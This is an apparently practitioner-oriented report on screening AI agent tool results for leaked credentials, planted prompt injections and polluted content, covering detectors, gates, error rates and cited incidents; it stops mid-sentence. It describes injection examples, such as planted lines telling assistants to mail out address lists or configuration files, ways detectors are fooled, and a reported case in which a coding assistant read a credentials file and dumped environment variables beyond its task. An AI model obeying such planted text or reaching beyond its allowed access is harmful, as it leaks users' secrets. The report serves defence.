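# Screening tool results for secrets, injected instructions and pollution, and staying safe when the detector is fooled

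## What a result screen does and where it sits

A result screen is software that checks the text an AI agent gets back from its tools before the agent's language model reads it. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool (such as a web browser, mailbox or database), reads the result and chooses its next step. Much of what tools return comes from people the user has never met, and some of it contains information nobody meant to share. The screen looks for secrets, instructions an attacker has planted, and pollution, which is other material that makes the agent's work worse.

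Official guidance now recommends checks of this kind. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) is a paper from the US National Security Agency on the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools. It advises organisations to treat every tool output as untrusted input to the next stage, and suggests limiting the length of outputs, scanning for disallowed keywords and detecting planted instructions. It also warns that few ready-made proxies do this and that those are still maturing, so many teams will have to build or at least assemble their own.

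### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the opening hours of the town's recycling depot on a community wiki and mail them to a building's tenants. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model this request along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model can output either an answer or a tool call, and here it outputs a call to fetch the wiki page. The harness fetches the page and adds its text, the tool result, to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next step. The harness then runs the model again on the longer context, and the model outputs a call to the mail tool. This loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call.

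*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the full history with every model call, so each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next. A bad page that gets in once is therefore present at every later step, and a single task can run to hundreds of tool calls. The harness eventually compresses a long history into a summary, but the summary may carry the damage forward. Removing the page later breaks the exact prefix that Codex needs to reuse earlier computation. It is therefore most efficient to stop a bad result before it enters the context.

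The harness can step in at two points. The result screen sits between the tool's return and the context, and in the example it reads the wiki page. An action gate sits between the model's request for a call and the call itself, and it reads the proposed mail before it goes out. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model determines which tools to call, and the developer controls whether the calls run. If the gate refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result and typically tries another route or reports that it could not proceed.

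Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents both points for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where a developer can attach a script (a hook) to either. The hook that runs before a call can deny it outright. The hook that runs after a call can swap the result for another text before the model reads it, though the details leave room for a screen that only appears to work:

- A "block" decision from that later hook merely adds an explanation beside the result. The model still reads the original unless the hook also fills in a separate replacement field.
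- If the replacement has the wrong structure for a built-in tool, Claude Code ignores it and passes on the original.
- The hook fires only after calls that succeed. Error text from a failed call goes through a different hook, which has no replacement field.
- The tool has already run by then. Files it wrote stay written, and telemetry has captured the original output, along with any password in it.

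### Why the model cannot sort data from instructions

A stranger could edit the wiki page and add a line telling AI assistants to send the tenants' address list to an outside mailbox. The user's request and the stranger's line would reach the model in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and the same network layers would handle both. Models therefore lack a hard architectural boundary between instructions and data, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) puts it.

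SQL injection is an earlier case of this confusion, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the cure to parameterised queries rather than better recognition of hostile queries. Parameterised queries fix the structure of a command before the visitor's input arrives, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar. Natural language has no grammar that separates code from data, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix of the SQL kind. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy",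 a program that an outsider can talk into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

Harnesses wrap each piece of text in tags that mark it as coming from the user, the model or a tool, and developers train models to give tool text less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activations reflect those tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell which tag surrounded each passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags. When they ran it on a conversation, however, its output followed the style of the text rather than the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under user tags.

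The measured confusion also predicted how agents behaved. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The study's commercial models were from the GPT-5 generation or slightly older, and newer ones may well resist more of these attempts. Still, Google (2026) wrote in its June guidance for developers of browser agents that it is impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself.

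*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary. A screen outside the model has the same difficulty if its detector is a language model or a smaller relative of one, because the detector also has to guess from the text what is an instruction and what is a report. David C counts detection among the attempts to overlay this distinction on a technology that does not have it.

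### Secrets, injections and pollution

The depot page can go wrong in other ways, and some of them involve no attacker at all.

A secret is a credential or piece of private data that should not reach the model, its logs or an outside party. For example, a volunteer may have pasted the password for the depot's booking system into the page's notes. The harm is disclosure, which begins as soon as the harness passes the page on, even if the agent never uses the password.

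An injection is text that an adversary plants in a tool result to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. It can cause any harm that the agent is able to do with the user's permissions. Injections can come through trustworthy sites too. Google warns of "contaminated outputs", where such a site returns a stranger's comment along with its own content.

Pollution is irrelevant, stale, excessive, synthetic or false material that makes the agent's work worse, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if last winter's opening hours still appear above the current ones, the agent could send every tenant to a locked gate. Google recommends that agents reject any tool response over a set length, because a context near the model's limit leads to lost information or degraded reasoning, and because more untrusted text gives an attacker more room.

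| Content | Who writes it | What a detector can look for | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Usually the owner or a colleague, by accident | Known formats and known values | Disclosure to the model, its logs or an outsider; someone must replace the credential |
| Injection | An attacker | Text that tries to direct the agent, or that asks for something outside the user's request | An action taken with the user's permissions |
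| Pollution | Anyone, including the tool itself | Length, age, repetition, relevance to the request, conflict with other sources | A worse answer, often with no visible sign of trouble |

The borders between secrets, injected instructions and pollution are not sharp. If a rival edits the page to give a false closing time, the edit is malicious but still counts as pollution, because it misinforms the agent without trying to direct it. The kinds can also combine. *The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three conditions that must hold before an outsider can make an agent leak data: the agent has a confidential value in its context, access to untrusted content, and tools that act on the outside world. If the screen misses a secret in one result, the agent has a confidential value in its context, and an injection in a later result can instruct the agent to send it out. Screening for secrets therefore limits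 what a missed injection can steal, at least from tool results.

### Detector and gate

A detector scores a text for one kind of unwanted content, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict, "flagged" or "clean". A separate gate determines what happens next. It may drop the page, mask a line, ask a person, stop the task or let everything through. For the depot page, a sensible gate might mask the password, discard the whole page because of the planted line, and merely attach a date to the old opening hours.

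Many products merge detection and policy. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) criticises scanners that combine the description of a tool and the policy judgement about it in a single decision before use. The same objection applies to result screens. When one component does both jobs, an operator cannot change the policy without modifying the detector, and after an incident it is hard to tell which of the two failed.

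A gate does not need a detector. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a fixed rule that takes the name of the proposed tool, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" without using a language model. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety work, has a gate that sends consequential calls to a human when there is a sign of manipulation or when a request for data is too broad. Only the manipulation rule depends on the detector's accuracy, so the rule about broad requests still works when the detector is wrong.

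*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a design pattern for checking tool results, called the "Tool-Result Boundary Gate". The software intercepts the raw result before it joins the context, and a stack of different detectors sorts the content into a stable set of attack families. The software then applies a policy, chosen per family or per tool, that blocks the text, flags it with metadata, or sanitises it by quoting it in a way that marks it as data. In this report's terms, the whole pattern is a result screen, with detectors and a gate inside it. Because the screen sits outside the model, an operator can audit it independently and add it to an existing agent without retraining.

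Munirathinam claims credit for naming the pattern but not for inventing it, and cites four systems from April to July 2026 as independent examples of scanning tool output before it re-enters the context. This looks somewhat overstated, because the same paper's survey of related work describes one of the four, ClawGuard, as blocking tool calls whose arguments break a policy, and another, Prismata, as confining what a web agent may do. Those are closer to action gates. Munirathinam acknowledges that the pattern offers no provable guarantee and does not replace restrictions on what the agent can do.

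A detector is fooled when it returns a confident "clean" on bad content, whether because an attacker disguised the content or because the file format is unfamiliar. If a detector instead crashes or times out, it gives no answer, and the designer can choose in advance whether the system then blocks the content (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open so that a bug in a gate does not stop legitimate work. Neither setting helps when the detector is fooled, because it did give an answer. Protection then has to come from a gate that does not use the detector's verdict.

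### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks the threshold above which a text is flagged. The detection rate is the share of unwanted texts that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that are flagged.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on tool results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. One was PIGuard, an open injection detector released in 2025. The counts below follow from the rates Liu reports for PIGuard at its default threshold and at one strict enough to flag only about 1% of harmless results.

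| Threshold | Tool results | Flagged | "Clean" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 432 injected | 316 | 116 | Detection rate 73.1% |
| Default | 585 harmless | 117 | 468 | False-positive rate 20.0% |
| Strict | 432 injected | 9 | 423 | Detection rate 2.1% |
| Strict | 585 harmless | about 6 | about 579 | False-positive rate about 1% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard catches most injections but also blocks a fifth of ordinary traffic. It gave one harmless result, a confirmation that a password had been updated, the maximum score of 1.00. At the strict threshold, where the false-positive rate is 1%, it catches almost no injections. PIGuard does badly on this material. The best detector in the study caught 82.2% of injections at the same false-positive rate, so the tradeoff is less severe for some products.

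False alarms also add up over a task, because a single flagged result is enough to block it. On a separate set of 339 harmless results from 97 tasks, PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 29.5% of the results, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Neither rate measures what the agent does next. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that the presence of an injection and the success of an attack are distinct events, because a model may ignore a planted line that the detector missed. *The Framing Gap* separates the two by running each case with clean and with poisoned content. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent keeps a dummy secret private in the clean run and leaks it in the poisoned one.

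### The threat model

The threat model that fits a result screen comes from Liu. The attacker controls part of the data that a tool returns, such as a calendar entry, the body of an email, a product review or a table cell, but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. The attacker may want to cause a consequential action, have the agent do an unrelated task, or change how it answers the user's own question. Threat models don't cover accidental secrets and ordinary pollution, because nobody is trying to get them past the screen.

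A result screen misses instructions that a hostile website may hide in a tool's description, because the description enters the context before any tool has run. Google advises developers to scan these descriptions separately. A result screen also doesn't address malicious users, compromised operators or poisoned training data.

An attacker who cannot change the detector may still know how it works. Munirathinam assumes an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and alters the attack in response. This attacker has access to the source code, the thresholds and the published test results, but not to information specific to one installation, such as its record of earlier suspicious traffic. That is the prudent assumption for any screen built from public components. Liu tested only the fixed attacks that ship with public benchmarks, and so treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

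## Finding secrets in tool results

Accidental secrets should be easier to catch than injections because nobody has tried to disguise them, but many look like ordinary text. A password may be a word and a year, and a harmless file identifier may look exactly like a key. No single method handles both cases, so secret detectors usually combine several.

### Where a secret goes after the tool returns it

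An organisation that already checks its agent's outgoing mail and web requests still needs to screen incoming results. Unless the model runs on the organisation's own machines, adding a result to the context sends it to an outside company. A password in an early result is then sent again with every later model call. The harness typically saves the conversation as a transcript too, and monitoring tools may copy the conversation into logs that more people can read. Any later tool call can also send the password elsewhere, either because of an injection or because the model includes too much in a message.

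TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed with its monitoring tool, AI Scout. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project without the file, it fetched all of the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. It acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials only after that. A filter on outgoing mail would not have caught any of this, because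 the secrets leaked through the calls to the AI model.

How much such a leak matters depends on what the provider does with the text. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of this by the industrial security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, the researchers sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake credentials. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, each planted secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it revealed which prompt had leaked.

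The test found signs that at least three providers had exposed data. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), tried some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. Resellers on an AI marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features, without exploiting any flaw. Some providers offer "zero data retention", a setting under which they should not store prompts, but Moore says it binds only the first service that receives a prompt. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone opened planted addresses days after the researchers had sent them under that setting.

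OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model hosts, responded by dropping three providers without naming them. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises accounts published by several hosts. At Together AI, a coding agent had exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts, putting any secrets in those prompts at risk. At Novita, a routing mistake sent some requests to another company's servers from late May until November 11.

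Techno-Science points out that the test does not show that all AI providers leak. A visit to a planted address is also weaker evidence than a login with a planted key, since an automatic link checker might open the address. The researchers put their secrets in prompts rather than in tool results, but a tool result also reaches the provider as part of the next prompt. One of their recommendations is to remove known credential formats from a prompt before it is sent.

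### Known formats, entropy and context words

The simplest detector is a list of regular expressions, search patterns that match the formats issuers use for their keys. An AWS access key ID, for example, usually consists of the letters AKIA and sixteen more capital letters or digits. Patterns run fast enough to check every result in full, and they rarely match the wrong text when a format is this distinctive. However, the key ID works more like a username. The secret is a separate forty-character string with no fixed marker, so a screen that masks only the AKIA string leaves the secret in place. Patterns also miss credentials from issuers that aren't on the list and passwords that people made up. Network Security Magazine gives the same warning about scrubbing known key formats from prompts.

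Entropy can find keys of unknown format. It measures how evenly a string spreads over the characters it contains, on the reasoning that software generates keys at random while people write words with repeated letters. If p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where the sum runs over the different characters in the string. In a random string of sixteen different characters, each has a share of 1/16 and contributes 4/16 of a bit, so the total is 4. In "opening_schedule", which also has sixteen characters, the letter e occurs three times and n twice, which brings the total down to 3.58.

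| String | What it is | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| q7Xv2LmZ9tKb4RwN | A random key | 4.00 |
| 3f9a1c7e5b0d2846 | A harmless file identifier | 4.00 |
| opening_schedule | A variable name | 3.58 |
| Recycling2026! | A password a person might choose | 3.52 |

A threshold of 3.8 would separate the random key from the variable name, but it would also flag the file identifier and miss the password, which scores lower than the variable name. No other threshold does better on the last two rows. A string of n characters also cannot score above log₂ n, so a threshold of 4.5 bits rules out everything shorter than 23 characters. Entropy therefore works best on long strings, but an agent's results contain many long random strings that are not secret, such as checksums, session numbers and database row identifiers.

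Context words help detect human-made passwords. The detector looks for words like "password", "token" or "api_key" and treats the value beside them as a secret, whatever it looks like. This would catch the line "password = Recycling2026!" in the notes on the depot's wiki page. It would miss "to get into the booking system, type Recycling2026!", and it could miss values in a table that are many lines below the column heading "password". It also wrongly flags placeholders such as "password = your-password-here", which are common in manuals.

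All of these methods compare characters, so they can fail when software has changed how the secret is written, which happens even without an attacker. Kubernetes, a system for running applications on clusters of machines, displays its stored secrets in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Web addresses replace the @ sign in a password with a code, and mail programs break long lines in the middle of a key. A screen can undo the common encodings and scan the decoded text alongside the original. It cannot try every transformation, and decoding doesn't help it find a password in a screenshot or a key split between two tool calls.

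### Trained classifiers

Unlike a pattern, a classifier can take into account the wording around a candidate. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained LLaMA-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to separate real secrets from false alarms among strings picked out by regular expressions. The test had 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 false alarms.

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are secrets, and recall is another name for the detection rate. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The trained model reached an F1 of 0.985. Flagging every candidate in the test would give an F1 of 0.67, because recall would be 100% but precision only 50%.

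That is a large gain, but only in reducing false alarms. Every string in the test had already matched a pattern, so the score does not reflect secrets that the patterns miss. If the patterns find 80% of the secrets in a set of tool results, a classifier that sees only the matched strings cannot find more than 80%.

The alternative is to have a language model read the whole text and find the secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) provides some evidence of how well this works, from building a benchmark of 194 credentials found in the JavaScript code of 113 enterprise applications. A language model extracted candidates from the code, then an analyst searched separately and added 27 credentials the model had missed. The model's recall was therefore at most 167 out of 194, or 86%, and lower if the analyst also missed some. When a second model, GPT-5.5, judged the first model's 247 candidates,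 it classified only 207 as secrets. A language model is useful as an extra detector, particularly for passwords in prose, but it is slower than patterns and cannot replace them.

A classifier for secrets should run on the organisation's own machines, because using an outside provider means sending it the text the screen is meant to hold back.

### Exact matching and live checks

An organisation keeps many of its secrets in a password vault, so a screen can search each tool result for those exact values. This finds "Recycling2026!" wherever it appears, even without a telltale format or a neighbouring word. Searching for long values almost never raises a false alarm. In the NordLayer case, exact matching would have worked well for the production passwords, since the company owned them and could have listed them in advance.

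The list then becomes a target itself. The screen can store a keyed hash of each secret instead of the plain value. This hash is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a separate key. The screen splits the result into candidate strings, computes their fingerprints and looks for matches. This works only if it cuts the text at exactly the right places. If a password appears in the middle of a longer web address, a search for the plain value would find it, but a fingerprint of the whole address would not match.

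Exact matching misses other people's secrets, new secrets not yet on the list, and altered forms of listed ones. An operator can add common encodings of each value, but Base64 alone needs three versions because the encoded form depends on where the value starts in the surrounding data. Very short values cause false matches. A four-digit door code, for example, would match years, prices and house numbers in many documents.

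Some scanners also check whether a key is live by trying it with its issuer. AWS, for instance, has a request that only returns the identity behind a key. If the key works, the string is almost certainly a credential, and the owner can prioritize that leak.

A negative answer from a live check is much weaker evidence, because the issuer may be unreachable, the key may work only from certain addresses, and most passwords have no public service that could check them. The agent also has to wait for the check. If a stranger planted the key as a trap, as Dragos did, trying it alerts them that someone has read the page. It is safer to mask a suspected key straight away and use live checks afterwards, on the organisation's own keys, to decide which to replace.

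### What published comparisons can tell a buyer

In the best-known comparison of scanners, Basak and colleagues tested nine tools on source code in 2023. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%. Gitleaks, an open-source tool, had the highest recall, at 88%, but more than half of its alerts were false. The tools have changed since, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much products can differ on the same material.

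*SecretSifter* (2026) is closer to the task of a result screen because it scans live web traffic, but its scores have important limitations. The author developed the tool, drew the benchmark from a single organisation's applications, and designed several detection categories with prior knowledge of the credentials used there. Some of the rival scanners received six extra rules but no comparable tuning. The paper therefore presents its recall figures as performance in that setting, not as an estimate for other organisations. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because the benchmark contains real credentials.

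*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues that recall generally matters more than precision, because a missed secret can lead to a severe breach. That is reasonable for a scanner that alerts a developer, who can dismiss a false alert in a few seconds. But a screen on tool results changes what the agent reads. If it masks a file identifier that the agent needs for its next call, the task fails, perhaps without anyone noticing why. Recall should still come first for production credentials, but a screen that masks every random-looking string would soon make a coding agent useless.

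### Redaction and references

When a detector flags a secret, the gate can usually redact it and keep the rest of the result. Redaction replaces the secret with a placeholder such as "[redacted]" or, more helpfully, "[redacted: booking password]". The agent looking up the depot's opening hours can still find them, because it doesn't need the booking password.

Other tasks need the value. Suppose an agent edits a configuration file in which the screen has masked the database password. If the agent writes the whole file back, the placeholder overwrites the real password and the application stops working. In the NordLayer case, the assistant had been sent to the file to get the GitLab token.

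A reference solves part of this problem. It is a placeholder that the tool layer, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, can turn back into the secret:

1. The screen finds the GitLab token in a result, stores it outside the context and puts a label such as "secret-ref-17" in its place.
2. The model outputs a later call to GitLab with that label where the token should go.
3. The tool layer checks that this label is valid for GitLab, inserts the real token and runs the call.
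4. The screen masks the token again if GitLab's response repeats it.

The check in the third step is essential. Without it, an injected instruction could make the agent email "secret-ref-17" to a stranger, and the tool layer would replace the reference with the real token. Each reference therefore needs a list of permitted tools and destinations, which belongs with the wider limits on permissions and outbound traffic. Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach, so that no tool returns it, is better still.

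References also have drawbacks. Developers must adapt every tool that needs to accept them. The model can no longer detect that a password contains a stray space or that two keys differ, unless the tool layer provides a function to check. Agents that can run arbitrary commands are harder to protect, because a command that receives the real value may print it in a different encoding, which the screen may miss. If the model must see a secret to complete a task, a person can approve a temporary credential that expires when the task ends.

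### Secrets in long results

A log file or a mailbox export can run to hundreds of pages, and some screens save time by reading only parts of it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) describes one such screen, which inspects what each tool returns as one step in a larger defence. The paper also presents a benchmark that tests agents against injections on a real machine with live mail, chat and web access.

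For long outputs, this step samples several regions, including the beginning, middle and end. It checks the samples with the same rules that the defence applies to tool arguments, looking for secret-like values, sensitive file paths, script fragments and network commands. A separate masking function replaces common secret formats with a placeholder. These include AWS, GitHub, Slack and OpenAI-style keys, as well as assignments such as "password = ...". The function can also process error messages, which may contain a password after a failed database connection. The step's findings also affect later decisions, because the defence can require human review of calls that could move data elsewhere once a session has touched something sensitive.

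Sampling is better than reading only the first page, but it can leave most of a long text unread. The paper gives no sample sizes, but three samples of 2,000 characters, for example, would cover only 10% of a 60,000-character result. A key at a random position would have about a 90% chance of falling at least partly outside them, and adding samples of the same size would increase coverage only in proportion. The paper also leaves open whether the masking function reads the full text. A key in an unsampled part would go through unless the function reads the full text and the key has a known format.

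With the whole defence switched on, the attack success rate for agents running GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to zero. Zhao and colleagues did not test the inspection of tool results separately, so it is unclear how much it contributed. They describe it as containment after the fact and credit the drop mainly to the rules that check tool calls before they run.

There is little reason to check only samples of a text for secrets, because pattern matching and exact matching are fast enough to run over all of it. Sampling makes more sense for slow detectors such as language models. A screen that processes a long text in pieces should overlap them by at least the length of the longest secret it looks for, or it will miss keys that straddle a boundary. Private encryption keys can exceed 3,000 characters, so the overlap may have to be larger than expected.

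### Planting fake secrets as a leak test

An organisation can use canaries to check its own screen for leaks, as Dragos did with AI providers. A canary is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it signals a leak. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Dragos canaries included AWS keys for an empty account. These keys could reveal a thief without giving away anything of value.

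hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a set of decoy servers with canary keys in what look like configuration files. When a thief tries one of the keys at AWS, the canary sets off an alert, and the server's records show which internet address took the key and what else the visitor did there. An early alert is valuable because thieves tried some of the Dragos keys within hours. An organisation that relies on finding a leaked key in its logs and replacing it the next morning could be too late.

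To test a screen, an operator can plant a different canary in each source the agent reads, such as a wiki page, a mailbox and a configuration file, and then give the agent ordinary tasks. The most direct check is to search the requests the harness sends to the model provider. Any canary in them got past the screen, even if nobody ever uses it. An alert from a canary shows that someone has used it, but a lack of alerts proves little, because a thief may copy a key and keep it for later.

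AWS keys are convenient canaries because their use is easy to monitor, but they are also among the easiest secrets for a pattern to catch. A screen may stop every one of them and still miss a password like "Recycling2026!", so the test set should include made-up passwords in running prose, encoded copies of keys, and values deep inside long files. To test the provider, the operator has to exempt a few canaries from masking, since a working screen would stop them all, and then watch for anyone using them.

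## Finding injected instructions

Whether a sentence in a tool result is an injection depends partly on what the user asked for, which the tool result doesn't contain. A leaked key, by contrast, is a secret no matter what the agent is working on. Injection detectors differ in whether they receive the user's request along with the text, and in whether they run before or after the agent's model has read the text.

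### What the detector has to decide

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a project. The project's README has instructions to install some packages, copy a sample configuration file and run the tests. A stranger wrote these instructions, but the agent should follow them because the user asked for a working setup. Now suppose someone has added a line telling AI assistants to send the finished configuration file, including passwords, to an outside address. The line is phrased as an instruction like the others, but the user's request doesn't require sending the file anywhere.

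A detector should look for text that tries to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. One that looks only for instructions would flag both versions of the README, along with most manuals, recipes and emails from colleagues. Meta ran into this problem with the first version of Prompt Guard, its family of injection classifiers, which had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label in the second version because the objective was too broad to be useful, according to that version's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*.

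The narrower question still has hard cases. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user wanted an agent to buy a pencil set online. The agent's context also held an email from someone called Alice, who asked for a replacement light bulb and gave her username and password to pay for it. The paper's monitor flagged the email as an injection, although the benchmark treats it as harmless. A human assistant would want to know who Alice is and whether she really sent the message, and could not find out from the text alone.

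### Small trained classifiers

The detectors that use the least compute are small neural networks that classify text. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard both build on DeBERTa, an older type of language model that labels text rather than writing it. The classifier receives the tool result but not the user's request. It splits the result into tokens, processes them all in one pass and outputs a score for "malicious".

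Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words, so the screen has to cut longer results into pieces and scan each one. Each additional piece is another chance for a false alarm. A page of 60,000 characters is about 15,000 tokens, or 30 pieces. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, of harmless pages of that length. As with secrets, the pieces should overlap.

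A classifier can learn the wrong pattern from its labelled examples. Attacks often contain the word "ignore", so a classifier may treat the word itself as an attack. In *InjecGuard*, later renamed PIGuard, Li and Liu (2024) describe a programmer asking whether a warning in some code is safe to ignore. A leading open classifier of the time flagged the question.

To measure this problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find words typical of attacks, then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of those words. None of the four open classifiers they tested classified more than 60% of the sentences correctly.

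Their remedy starts with an ordinary classifier, trained on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections:

1. Feed every token in the vocabulary to the classifier on its own. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one that it flags reveals a bias.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences that combine these tokens.
3. Add the sentences to the training data and train the classifier again from scratch.

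The classifier's accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, while its detection rate on attacks went from 76% to 77%. Retraining from scratch mattered, because accuracy reached only 68% when Li and Liu trained the existing classifier further on the new sentences.

A good NotInject score means little without the detection rate, since a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, got 99.7% of the sentences right in the same study but caught only 28% of attacks. Newer models have reduced the trigger-word problem but not always eliminated it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other models flagged none. False alarms have other causes too, since PIGuard still flagged a fifth of harmless tool results in Liu's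 comparison of fifteen detectors.

Prompt Guard 2 has a different blind spot because it labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The planted line in the README adds a task without doing this, and it could be worded politely. Meta reports that the larger version prevented 81.2% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, with a 3% loss in completed work. Meta warns that attackers may develop ways around it, and recommends further training on texts from the operator's own application.

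### Language models as judges

An operator can also ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. The model needs no extra training for this, and it can explain its answer.

When the detector doesn't see the user's request, its accuracy depends heavily on the model. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, only the text and asked whether it contained injected instructions. The model wrongly flagged between 89% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the type of task. GPT-4o, also without the request, did much better in the InjecGuard study. It correctly classified about 91% of ordinary harmless texts and 87% of the NotInject sentences, and it caught 79% of attacks. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better.

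If the judge also receives the user's request, it can compare the request with the tool result and check, in the README example, whether sending the configuration file away has anything to do with setting up the project. In a 2026 experiment on web pages, covered below, two large judges that received the user's question separated attacks from other passages almost perfectly, while a small judge with the same prompt did much worse. These studies used different models and texts, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the request.

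The judge's prompt need not be specific to one agent. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes an open-source guardrail system whose judge, AlignmentCheck, uses a fixed prompt template. The template reduced injection risk across different agent frameworks without customisation, though operators can add examples from their own agent.

A judge's main weakness is that it also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can plant instructions for the judge as well as the agent. Passing the user's request to an outside judge also discloses it to another company.

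### Rule-based monitoring

AgentWatcher gives its judge an explicit list of rules and only a small part of the context. It runs after the agent's model has proposed an action, such as a tool call:

1. A language model processes the user's task, all the tool results so far and the proposed action. The monitor records its attention weights, which measure how strongly each token of the action draws on each earlier token.
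2. The monitor averages these weights over all the tokens of the action and over every part of the network that computes attention. This gives each context token i a weight a(i).
3. It slides a window of ten tokens along the context and scores each position as S(i) = (a(i) + a(i+1) + … + a(i+9)) / 10.
4. It keeps the three best windows that do not overlap, with 150 tokens before each and 50 after. The judge therefore reads about 630 tokens, however long the context is.
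5. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, receives these excerpts, a short description of the task, the proposed action and the rules. It writes a brief line of reasoning and a verdict, and quotes the injected text if it finds any.

Ten rules describe what counts as an injection, such as text that takes control away from the user's task or poses as a system message. Further rules for agents with tools classify as harmless any instructions the task needs, such as those in an ordinary README, and any content from a source the user named.

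That last exemption is risky. If a user asks for the depot's opening hours from the community wiki, the named source is a page that strangers can edit. The judge weighs all the rules together and may still flag a planted line, but this exemption counts against flagging it. An operator could limit the exemption to sources that outsiders cannot edit.

Wang and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. Most of the protection seems to come from the judge and its rules. When they gave the judge the full context instead of excerpts, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was the same, and a judge with no special training let through at most 2% of attacks. Selecting excerpts helped more on long code files, where it cut the success rate of one kind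 of attack from 10% to 3%.

A check takes 8.2 seconds on average, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions, such as shell commands or access to credentials. The monitor also runs later than a screen on tool results. The result is already in the context by then, so the monitor can stop the agent but cannot undo a disclosure to the model's provider.

### Known-answer detection

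Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness for planted instructions as a test. The screen gives a separate detection model an instruction to repeat a random key while ignoring the text that follows, and then appends the tool result. If the text is harmless, the model should output the key. If the text contains an injection, the model may follow that instead and leave the key out. With k for the key, d for the detection instruction, x for the tool result and g for the detection model, the rule is:

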